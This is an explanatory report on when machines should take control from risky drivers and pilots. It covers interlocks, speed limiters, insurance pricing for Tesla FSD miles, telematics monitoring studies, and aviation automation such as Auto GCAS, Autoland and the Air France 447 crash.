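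The device itself probably can't account for the whole 16%. Fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal American crashes had a drink-driving conviction in the preceding few years, so perfect interlocks in the cars of all the recently convicted drivers would have prevented less than a tenth of those crashes. Some people may avoid drinking and driving because they fear having to install an interlock. States that pass strict laws may also differ in other ways, such as doing more policing.

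Many offenders never install an ignition interlock. When California tested mandatory interlocks in four counties from 2010, the share of convicted drink-drivers who installed one rose from about 2% to 42%. People could avoid the requirement by not applying for a licence or by saying they had no car. More offenders install an interlock when the alternative is tougher. When an Indiana court offered house arrest as the alternative, 62% of offenders chose the interlock, according to *Evaluation of a Program to Motivate Impaired Driving Offenders to Install Ignition Interlocks* (Voas, Blackman and colleagues, 2002).

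Low installation rates greatly reduce the benefit of interlocks. If an interlock prevents two-thirds of repeat offences and 42% of offenders install one, the programme prevents at most 28% of repeat offences. It prevents fewer if the people who refuse are the most likely to reoffend.

### Japan's restricted licence for older drivers

Japan has had a voluntary version since May 2022. Drivers can ask for a licence that covers only cars with automatic emergency brakes and a system that limits sudden acceleration when the driver presses the wrong pedal. The government aimed it at older people who worry about their driving but don't want to stop. The technology suits the risk well, because confusing the pedals is a familiar cause of crashes among older drivers.

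Very few people seem to have asked for the restricted licence, while hundreds of thousands a year give up driving. Drivers gain little from the scheme, because anyone can buy a car with these safety features and keep a full licence, which also lets them borrow cars that lack them. People who doubt their own driving may therefore prefer to buy the safer car or stop driving.

A restricted licence would be more attractive if the alternative were losing the licence. For example, a driver who failed a road test could keep driving, but only in a car with these safety features. This would resemble the limiter permits in Georgia and Washington State, except that the risk would come from age-related decline instead of recklessness.

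### Mild assistance for everyone

The European Union's rule reaches far more people than any of these programmes. It has applied to new models since 2022 and to every new car since 2024. Europeans buy roughly 10 million new cars a year, while Virginia had 90 devices in use after three months. But replacing the whole fleet will take over two decades, and people who drive old cars will get speed assistance last.

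The European system is also much weaker, since drivers can override it or switch it off. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, expects the rule to cut road deaths by 20%, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*. This looks optimistic, because if speeding contributes to about 30% of deaths, as it did in Washington State, the system would have to prevent two-thirds of those deaths even though speeding drivers can turn it off. It might do somewhat better than this suggests if it also slowed ordinary drivers a little, since lower speeds make crashes less deadly.

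A weak device in many cars can prevent more crashes than a strong device in a few. Suppose ordinary drivers crash once every 20 years and the European system prevents only 1% of their crashes. In 10 million cars, it would prevent 5,000 crashes a year. Now suppose New York's 10,000 drivers crash five times as often and a strict limiter prevents 20% of their crashes. The limiter would prevent 500 crashes a year, which is 100 times as many per car but a tenth as many in total. These effects are guesses, but the difference in scale is real. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Hard Stops for Super Speeders* (2026) describes the people covered by the early American programmes as "a very limited population".

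Americans have so far accepted strict limits on a few drivers more readily than mild warnings for everyone. McMurray reports that California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required speed warnings in new cars, saying that vehicle standards were a federal matter. Eight states and D.C. have passed speed-limiter laws for dangerous drivers, often by large majorities in both parties. The Illinois Senate voted 49 to 9 for its law, according to Families for Safe Streets. Most voters don't expect such a law to apply to them.

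The two approaches could share the same equipment. New European cars can already detect the speed limit, so a court could order a stricter setting that the driver can't switch off. This might cost much less than fitting a separate device. In the US, however, Georgia's Senate Bill 160 excludes speed controls built in by the manufacturer from its definition of a limiter, so a driver whose car could already enforce the limit would still have to pay for a second device.

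## How do insurance prices and monitoring change behaviour?

Insurance prices can steer risky drivers towards automation without a court order. If premiums reflect the driver's risk on miles they drive themselves and the car's risk on automated miles, the riskiest drivers save the most by letting the car drive. Some American insurers now charge less for automated miles, though only some of their discounts depend on how well the customer drives. In the main study of monitoring, drivers who agreed to it made about 30% fewer claims while their insurer monitored them, but the improvement ended when monitoring stopped.

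### How prices can assign automation

If insurance premiums only cover expected claims, a driver saves money by choosing whichever causes fewer crashes, driving by hand or automated driving. For example, two hypothetical drivers each cover 10,000 miles a year. The careful one crashes twice per million miles, the risky one ten times, and the automated system three times. If each crash costs the insurer $20,000, a year of driving by hand costs the careful driver $400 in premiums and the risky one $2,000. A year of automated driving costs either of them $600. The risky driver would therefore save $1,400 by switching to automated driving, while the careful one would pay $200 more.

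Other ways of charging weaken this incentive or give it to the wrong driver.

| How the insurer charges | Careful driver's saving from automation | Risky driver's saving from automation |
|---|---|---|
| User risk on manual miles, machine risk on automated miles | −$200 | $1,400 |
| One flat premium of $1,200, whoever drives | $0 | $0 |
| Average rate on manual miles, machine risk on automated miles | $600 | $600 |
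| User risk on manual miles, half price on automated miles | $200 | $1,000 |

With a flat premium, neither driver saves anything by letting the machine drive. If the insurer knows the machine's risk but not each driver's, both drivers save $600 by switching, so the careful driver has a reason to use a machine that crashes more often than they do. A discount for automated miles therefore targets the right drivers only if the insurer also bases each person's premium on their own driving risk.

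Most insurance has been closer to the flat premium. Dewees (2016), in *Are Automated Vehicles Coming at the Right Speed?*, wrote that most drivers' premiums respond only modestly to their crashes, and not at all to risky driving that causes no crash or ticket. He lacked data on how much of the cost of their crashes drivers bear, so he assumed 25%. At that share, the risky driver's incentive to hand over the driving falls from $1,400 a year to $350.

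Even a premium that tracks risk perfectly reflects only what the insurer pays out. In data from Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), 58% of a large insurer's customers in one typical American state had liability cover of $50,000 or less. A fatal crash does far more harm than that, and the premium doesn't reflect the harm above the policy's limit. Prices therefore tend to give dangerous drivers too little reason to hand over control.

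### What insurers charge for automated miles

In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began selling car insurance that halves the price of miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must supervise it. Lemonade charges the normal rate for manual miles, and customers give it access to their car's data so it can see which miles FSD drove. The offer started in Arizona and has since spread to Oregon, Colorado and Missouri. It initially required recent Tesla hardware, but in October Lemonade (2026) extended it to older cars.

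The percentage discount is the same for everyone, but drivers who pay more per mile save more dollars per mile, as the last row of the table shows. Halving the price is right for each customer if the software halves each customer's crash rate. If the risk is instead the same whoever is in the car, careful drivers would pay too little for automated miles and risky drivers too much. Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said that the discount reflects how much a driver improves by using the software, not how well the software drives alone (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*). That explanation fits a percentage discount, but the software could halve crashes on average without helping every driver equally.

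Total bills may fall by less than half. Where Lemonade charges by distance, customers pay a base rate plus a few cents per mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes the discount as a cut to the per-mile rate. With a hypothetical base rate of $40 a month and a per-mile rate of 6 cents, halved for automated miles, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would pay $100 driving by hand and $70 with every mile automated.

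The discount relies on Tesla's own safety data. Tesla reports 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 63% fewer on non-highway roads and 14% fewer on highways. A customer who uses the software only on highways would get half off for a much smaller improvement in safety. Owners also choose when to switch it on, so automated miles may be safer partly because people drive by hand when conditions are bad. Recamara reports that in March 2026, American regulators stepped up an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas after finding that the software may fail to detect glare or other poor visibility until just before a crash.

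Tesla sells insurance too, and its newest formula depends explicitly on how well the customer drives. Each car has a score from 0 to 100 that reflects habits such as hard braking, speeding and driving late at night. Tesla's *Safety Score* explains how version 3.0 combines manual and automated miles:

score used for pricing = share of miles automated × 100 + share driven by hand × driver's own score

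Automating half of a driver's miles raises a score of 60 to 80, or a score of 90 to 95. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* notes that a driver who already scores 100 gains nothing. A higher score lowers the premium, so the worst manual drivers have the most to gain from using the software.

This is close to the ideal rule in the example. Tesla calculates the driver's own score from a predicted number of collisions per million miles. The score falls linearly from 100 at about 0.33 collisions to 60 at about 1.02, so averaging scores is equivalent to averaging collision rates. The formula counts manual miles at the driver's predicted risk and automated miles at a fixed risk of 0.33, the same as for a manual driver with a perfect score.

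Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that Tesla introduced the formula in April for new policies in six states. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* shows that automated miles previously didn't count towards the score, so the score gave drivers no reason to let the car drive. Tesla also has a simpler scheme that discounts certain coverages by up to 10%, depending on the share of miles automated. Good and bad drivers who automate the same share of their miles get the same percentage discount.

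Any insurer will find it hard to estimate the machine's risk. *Credibility weighting*, the method described earlier for blending a driver's record with a group average, needs a long record and a stable risk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) points out that automated cars have covered relatively few miles, and that their risk changes over time and between cities. Waymo's 88% to 92% reduction in claims, for example, is a poor guide to how a supervised system will perform in another city.

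An insurer could also prevent risky drivers from taking back control. State Farm, a large American insurer, applied for a patent on this idea in 2015 and received it in 2019 (*Autonomous vehicle control assessment and selection*, 2019). The abstract in longform.social's *Autonomous Vehicle Control Assessment and Selection* (2023) describes a car that, with the customer's permission, identifies the driver and looks up a profile of how that person drives. If the driver asks to switch off an automated feature, the car compares the feature's risk with the profile and keeps the feature on if it is safer than the driver. Insurers might offer a discount for cars with this function.

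This is the allocation rule from earlier, applied each time the driver asks for control. Its weakness is that the car has to estimate its own risk. If glare blinds a camera and the car doesn't detect the problem, a driver with a bad record may be the only one who knows that the car is in danger. State Farm's patent also doesn't mean that the company sells such a system.

### What happens when insurers watch people drive

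Charging drivers for their own risk requires monitoring how they drive, which can also make them drive better. Nine of the ten largest American insurers offer such monitoring, according to Consumers’ Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*.

Jin and Vasserman studied the first major programme of this kind, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked distance, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and it could beep when it recorded driving that would lower the driver's score. Customers who signed up got an average of 4.6% off their first premium. Their scores then changed their later premiums, lowering them by 7% on average. Only about 10% to 20% of customers completed the monitoring.

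Monitored drivers made fewer claims than other customers. This may be because safer people volunteered, which is *selection*, or because drivers took more care while the insurer was watching. Insured drivers have less reason to be careful, since a driver who speeds saves time while the insurer pays most of the costs of a crash. This lack of care is called *moral hazard*. Monitoring reduces it because risky driving now raises the driver's future premium.

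To separate the two, Jin and Vasserman compared each volunteer's claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Volunteers made 23% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. They used the device for an average of 142 days, so the estimated reduction for a full six months is 29.5%. Claims rose when monitoring ended, and both groups then followed the same trend. The effect of alcohol interlocks also disappears after they are removed.

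While the monitoring lasted, volunteers made 0.014 fewer claims per six months than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. About 0.009 of that difference (64%) came from the change in behaviour, or moral hazard, and the rest came from selection.

The scores also reflected lasting differences in risk. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of volunteers made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. Insurers can therefore use the scores to rank drivers by risk, even though people drive better than usual while monitored.

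The study has to infer the effect of monitoring from what happened when it stopped, because the insurer had no record of volunteers' claims before they joined. The result applies only to people who volunteered. Jin and Vasserman suggest that those who refuse may be less able to change how they drive, in which case compulsory monitoring would reduce claims by less than 30% on average. Voluntary monitoring has little effect on total claims because so few people take part. If 15% of customers volunteer and make 30% fewer claims, total claims fall by less than 5%.

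Drivers who expect a bad score have a reason to refuse monitoring, and many people dislike being watched. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid monitoring, and that safer drivers mind it less. Of the drivers who started, 27% didn't finish. Almost all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect and charged no penalty for leaving.

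In theory, an insurer could get drivers to accept monitoring by raising the price for everyone it doesn't monitor. The safest unmonitored drivers would then agree to monitoring to avoid the higher price, which would raise the average risk of the rest and justify another increase. Eventually only the most dangerous drivers would still refuse. Jin and Vasserman find that this spiral doesn't happen, because people dislike monitoring and can switch to a competitor. The insurer they studied also kept its price for unmonitored drivers unchanged, mainly to satisfy regulators.

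NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) estimates a modest total gain from monitoring of about $13 per driver per year, roughly two-thirds of it from safer driving. A larger sign-up discount would attract many more people, and the most profitable pricing would raise the gain to about $21.

Monitoring also affects whether a machine is safer than the driver it would replace. Suppose a driver crashes four times per million miles normally but 2.8 times when monitored. A machine that crashes three times per million miles would be safer than this driver only if the driver were unmonitored. Permanent monitoring might then be a better policy than automation, if people kept responding to it. The study can't show whether they would, because nobody had the device for long.

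### How the incentives can backfire

People may take less care when they expect a machine to rescue them. A driver with automatic emergency brakes might follow the car ahead more closely. Economists call this *offsetting behaviour*. Suppose a device would prevent 40% of crashes if nobody drove differently. If less careful driving then causes 20% more crashes, the total falls by only 28%. Less careful driving would have to cause 67% more crashes to cancel the benefit.

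The evidence that Dewees reviews is mixed. Peltzman argued in 1975, and Keeler confirmed in 1994, that American rules requiring cars to protect their occupants led to more aggressive driving, which put people outside the car at greater risk. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags and anti-lock brakes, but that the spread of these features didn't significantly reduce collisions or injuries. By contrast, Cohen and Einav found that enforcing seat-belt laws increased neither crashes nor deaths among people outside the car.

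Deaths per mile in the United States fell by 80% between 1966 and 2014. Drivers clearly didn't offset all the safety improvements of that period by driving less carefully, although safer roads and better medical care probably account for some of the fall. Some offsetting seems likely, but the amount probably depends on the device. A speed limiter allows little offsetting because the driver can't respond by going faster, and a passenger in a driverless taxi isn't driving at all.

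Supervised systems are more vulnerable to driver inattention. In a month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, drivers paid less attention as they got used to partial automation. Those whose cars also steered within the lane were twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as people driving manually, according to Streetsblog's *Study*. Nobody crashed, so the study doesn't show how much danger this added.

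The drivers who most need automation may also decline to use it, and Dewees points to seat belts as a precedent. In 2014, 13% of Americans in front seats didn't wear one, while at least 45% of the vehicle occupants who died were unbelted. Many people thus refuse even a cheap device that doesn't restrict their driving. The gap between the two figures doesn't show how much more dangerously unbelted people drive, since it exists partly because seat belts save lives.

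A better price might persuade some of them. Dewees recommends charging for how people drive and whether they use proven safety systems, which would also discourage offsetting behaviour. The evidence on how strongly people respond to prices is mixed. Customers in Jin and Vasserman's study missed out on an average of $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper insurer. Yet those who volunteered to be monitored drove much more safely for an average discount of 7%, or only about $44 on the average six-month premium of $632. Careless drivers may respond less than these volunteers did.

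People can improve a safety score without becoming safer. Hard braking lowers Tesla's score, so a driver might run an amber light instead of stopping sharply. Tesla avoids one such problem by not scoring the five seconds after a driver switches off the automation. Otherwise, a driver who had to brake hard to correct the software's mistake would lose points, and so might hesitate to brake.

Thresholds make gaming the score more tempting. If a discount starts at a score of 80, someone at 79 has a strong reason to gain a point by any means, while someone at 50 may not bother. A price that changes gradually with the score gives everyone some reason to improve.

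A subsidy for risky people can reward bad driving. Suppose a city pays $1,000 a year towards a self-driving car for anyone who scores below 60. Someone with a score of 62 could qualify by braking hard a few times, and would hardly mind a higher premium for manual driving if the car was about to do all the driving. The city could reduce this problem by judging eligibility on records from before it announced the subsidy. Tesla's pricing formula avoids the problem because, although automation raises bad drivers' scores by more, a better manual driver never ends up with a lower score at the same share of automated miles.

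Companies also respond to incentives. Software makers sell to people who can pay, who aren't necessarily the worst drivers. A discount for Tesla owners does nothing for a reckless driver whose old car lacks the software. Tesla also sells both the software and the insurance, so it has a reason to rate its own software generously. If cars driven by the software crash more than the perfect score implies, Tesla's insurance business pays the extra claims, but new subscriptions could more than cover the loss. Lemonade doesn't sell the software, so it has more reason to correct a discount that is too large.

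### Tesla's safety-score rule

In 2021 Tesla used its safety score for the opposite purpose, to keep risky drivers away from automation. Only about 2,000 drivers had access to the test version of Full Self-Driving before Tesla opened it to customers who could show they drove safely, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. After a driver requested the software from the dashboard, the car recorded collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, close following and how often it switched off its automation because the driver wasn't paying attention. Anyone who kept a high score for a week could use the software.

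Giving automation to careful drivers first makes sense when a human must catch the machine's mistakes. In the earlier example of partial automation, the careful driver caught 95% of the system's mistakes and the reckless one only 40%, so the system helped only the careful driver.

But as the system improves, the reckless driver comes to benefit more. If it makes only 2 dangerous mistakes per million miles instead of 10, the careful driver's crashes fall from 1 to 0.1 and the reckless driver's from 6 to 1.2. The reckless driver's reduction is more than five times as large, despite supervising the system just as badly as before. With these figures, the two drivers benefit equally at about 9 mistakes per million miles. The same company could therefore be right to restrict early software to its safest customers and later encourage its most dangerous ones to use it.

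But Tesla's test was a weak way to find people who would supervise the car well. Jin and Vasserman's results suggest that people drive better only while they are monitored, so a good week may be a poor guide to the months that follow. Four of the five measures also concerned ordinary driving, and only the fifth, the record of forced switch-offs, directly measured whether someone paid attention while the car drove.

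Tesla has since dropped the test and now provides the software to owners who buy it or subscribe. The score now affects what Tesla's insurance customers pay, and under version 3.0 the worst drivers have the strongest reason to use the software. A driver with a manual score of 50 who automates 90% of their miles gets a combined score of 95. Forced switch-offs still lower the manual score, but it counts for only a tenth of this driver's total, so the penalty for supervising badly shrinks as drivers use the software more.

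The safety of the new policy depends on how much the software still relies on the driver. Wininger said in January that such systems still require a certain level of skill from the driver. Tesla could test this by comparing crash rates between drivers with high and low manual scores when they use the software on similar roads. If the rates are about the same, giving every automated mile a perfect score is at least consistent between drivers. If bad drivers crash much more often, Tesla is giving its largest reward to the people least able to supervise the software.

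## What does aviation show about when a machine should take control?

Aviation mostly gives control to machines in response to the situation, and seldom because a particular pilot is risky. This works well when the machine can recognise an emergency and handle it to the end, but badly when the machine flies most of the time and then hands an emergency to a pilot who is out of practice.

### Limiting what every pilot can do

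*Flight envelope protection* keeps an aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and forces at which it flies safely. Airbus brought it to airliners with the A320 in 1988. When the pilot moves the control stick, computers check the movement against sensor readings such as speed, bank and *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and then move the control surfaces only as far as the limits allow. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can therefore pull the stick all the way back, and the aircraft will climb hard without *stalling*, which happens when the angle of attack gets so steep that the wing loses lift.

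The limits are the same for a new co-pilot as for a captain with 20,000 hours, and even very good pilots can benefit from them. In January 2009, birds disabled the engines of an A320 over New York, and all 155 people on board survived when the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the limits let him pull the stick fully back before touchdown without risking a stall.

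Boeing made the limits on its 777 softer. A pilot can exceed them by pulling harder, much as European drivers can override a speed limiter by pressing harder on the accelerator. The choice between softer and firmer limits depends on whether the designer expects the pilot or the sensors to be wrong more often.

Sensors sometimes fail. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down during normal cruise. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

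A design flaw in shared software can also endanger a whole fleet, whereas a reckless pilot endangers one aircraft at a time. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that pushed the nose down in response to a single angle-of-attack sensor, and false readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

### Acting just before a crash

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged jets into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 acts only when such a crash is imminent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it predicts a collision from the jet's position and a digital terrain map, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Defence Blog reports that the system needs no input from the pilot, who can override it.

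Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22 saves.

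Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system activated at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the system's designers gave avoiding false activations a higher priority than saving the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system kept pulling them up when they were in no danger, it would interfere with their missions and give them good reason to switch it off. A needless pull-up could also cause a collision with another jet.

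*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists further "do no harm" requirements. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene. Testers at Edwards Air Force Base made false activations less likely by adjusting the predicted flight paths and altitude buffers. Public accounts usually report the number of saves but not the number of false activations, so it is hard to tell how well the adjustments worked.

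It can be better to assign control by the moment than by the person. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a pilot is disoriented 0.1% of the time, and crashes 1,000 times per million hours while disoriented but only once per million hours while alert. The pilot's overall rate is about 2 crashes per million hours. A machine that crashes 10 times per million hours is five times as dangerous, so a planner who had to choose one of them for the whole flight would choose the pilot. But if the machine took over only while the pilot was disoriented, the overall rate would fall to about 1 crash per million hours.

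False activations reduce this benefit. If the machine also took over by mistake for a tenth of the time the pilot was alert, the rate would rise back to 1.9.

As with drowsy drivers, responding to a pilot's current condition also avoids having to predict who will be dangerous. According to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), more than half of the events that incapacitate airline pilots can't be predicted by medical screening.

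### Landing without a pilot

Small aircraft often carry only one pilot, so there may be nobody to take over if the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland is designed for this emergency. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It selects a suitable runway based on factors such as distance, weather and fuel, alerts air traffic control, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

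Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on December 20, 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that the two pilots on board were not incapacitated. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), which corrected an early report that the pilot was incapacitated, describes a sudden loss of cabin pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. An emergency descent mode started automatically, and the pilots then let Autoland continue to a landing.

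Two conscious pilots chose to leave control with a machine designed mainly for when the pilot can't fly. That may have been sensible, since a loss of cabin pressure can impair judgment and oxygen masks make it harder to communicate. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported that, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

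A single success is weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail, because it is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Test landings are much better evidence. But even an imperfect machine is worth having if the alternative is a passenger who has never flown a plane.

Older aircraft can also use the system. This King Air dated from 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

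### Better displays for everyone

Giving everyone better technology doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. In the early 2000s, makers of light aircraft replaced dials with *glass cockpits*, which show flight data on computer screens and often add moving maps, weather and a more capable autopilot. By 2006, more than 90% of new light piston aircraft had them, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010).

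To test whether the change had made flying safer, the NTSB counted accidents from 2002 to 2008 among single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006, comparing those with glass cockpits to those without. It then used an FAA survey of flying hours to estimate accident rates for 2006 and 2007. The counts below come from AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) and Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*, and the rates come from the Plane & Pilot article.

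| | Conventional dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 141 | 125 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 16% | 31% |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The overall accident rates were almost the same with and without glass cockpits, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with them. Pilot inexperience doesn't explain this, since the pilots in the glass-cockpit accidents had more flying hours and higher qualifications.

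How people used the aircraft explains at least part of the difference in accident rates. Flying schools used more of the conventional aircraft, which have dials, and students tend to have minor accidents during take-off and landing. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft made longer trips and flew more often in cloud, where accidents are more likely to be fatal. The fatal accident rates are also based on few accidents, and Plane & Pilot notes that only 25% of owners of conventional aircraft and 33% of owners of glass-cockpit aircraft answered the survey.

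A larger study suggests that the type of aircraft matters more than the display. In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, Kenny tracked more than 20,000 piston aircraft built from 1996 to 2010 and found only minimal differences between glass cockpits and dials within each class of aircraft. Among glass-cockpit aircraft, 43 of the 104 accidents in newer designs were fatal, compared with 16 of the 116 in older models. Almost all of the fast new designs had glass cockpits, so comparing all aircraft together would make the screens look deadlier than they were. The study measured years in service instead of flying hours, and its publisher later took it down, according to AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety*.

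These studies don't show the fall in deaths that the NTSB had expected from glass cockpits, but they don't show that glass cockpits cause deaths either. One possible reason is offsetting behaviour, where a pilot with a weather map sets out on a trip that a pilot with dials would have cancelled. The studies can't test this, because people who already planned to fly in bad weather may have been more likely to buy the new aircraft.

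Glass cockpits also leave the pilot in charge. A terrain map on the display helps only if the pilot looks at it, understands it and turns in time, whereas Auto GCAS can save a pilot who is unconscious.

### When the machine hands back control

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still rely on people for the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly, and gets little practice at the task itself. If the machine disengages, something has probably gone wrong, so an operator whose skill has faded needs more of it than usual.

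Air France Flight 447 is the best-known example of a failed takeover. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. Without reliable airspeed data, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling.

The French accident investigators, the BEA, found that the pilot at the controls repeatedly pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

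The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may have lacked this skill all along rather than lost it. Either way, the blocked sensors disabled both the autopilot and the stall protection, leaving the pilots with a harder task and fewer safeguards.

Experiments show that pilots' thinking skills are more likely to fade than their hand-flying skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map, working out the next step and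 recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered less while the automation was flying did better at these tasks.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann found that hand-flying is also worse among pilots with less recent practice. They randomly selected 126 airline pilots and had them fly a landing approach in a simulator by hand, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots also fly larger aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference.

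The two results are compatible, because a pilot can lose some precision and still fly well enough to land. Casner and colleagues' finding is more worrying when a pilot must suddenly take over, since the crew of Flight 447 failed mainly to understand what was happening. Similar concerns arise when doctors rely on AI to read scans.

For a risky driver, skill loss could eventually cancel the benefit of automation. Suppose such a driver crashes 10 times per million miles. Over that distance, a self-driving car crashes twice through its own mistakes and hands back control in 20 emergencies. If the driver crashes in 4 of them, the total is 6 crashes. If the driver's skills have faded after a year and they crash in 10, the total is 12, more than the original 10. A short trial would miss this, because the driver would still have most of their skill.

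There are two ways to reduce the danger. The car could stop safely by itself instead of handing an emergency to the driver, just as Autoland completes a landing by itself. Or the driver could keep practising, though this means letting a risky person drive on some trips. A speed limiter causes much less skill loss than a self-driving car because the person still drives. If a court required someone to use a driverless car for two years, it would make sense to test their driving before giving back control.

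### Responding to the pilot's state

Adaptive automation usually gives the machine more work when the person is struggling, but it can also give work back to a person who has stopped paying attention.

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the effect of giving work back to people. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch the system's failures. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions.

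Participants in one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures took it over. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. All the groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the task was automated again.

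Giving the worst performers less automation makes sense when a person must catch the machine's errors, as with Tesla's early safety-score rule, even though it seems to contradict automating by user risk. A short period of manual work may make people better at catching those errors. For partial automation in cars, though, practicing on a busy road would be riskier than practicing in a simulator.

Adaptive automation can also respond to physical signs such as closing eyes. *DEV* proposes an adjustable system for cars that would estimate how much of the driving the driver is currently fit to do and how much the car can do. If the two together fell short of the whole task, the car would make a safety stop. *DEV* reports no experiment, and measuring a person's state is difficult. Rutten and colleagues found that sensors for the eyes, heart and brain aren't yet accurate enough to detect an incapacitated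 pilot as reliably as a co-pilot can. A co-pilot can notice sweating or strange behaviour and ask whether something is wrong.

### Sorting pilots by risk

Insurers are the main exception to aviation's practice of treating pilots alike. A policy for a private aircraft commonly names the pilots it covers or sets minimum qualifications for any others. For example, an insurer might require 500 hours of total experience, 25 hours in the same model and a licence to fly in cloud. A new owner with too few hours may have to complete a course or fly with an instructor first.

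Insurers often require training before they cover a pilot who is moving to a glass cockpit, according to AeroSafety World. They tailor the training to the individual, but requirements differ between insurers. At the time of the NTSB study, the FAA had no equivalent rule for specific equipment. Two similar pilots could therefore get very different preparation for the same aircraft.

These requirements are meant to make the pilot safer rather than replace the pilot. Training can be the better choice if it costs less than a machine and lowers user risk enough. But total hours are a crude measure of skill, since a pilot with 5,000 hours may hardly have flown this year. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that insurers should give a lot of weight to recent flying.

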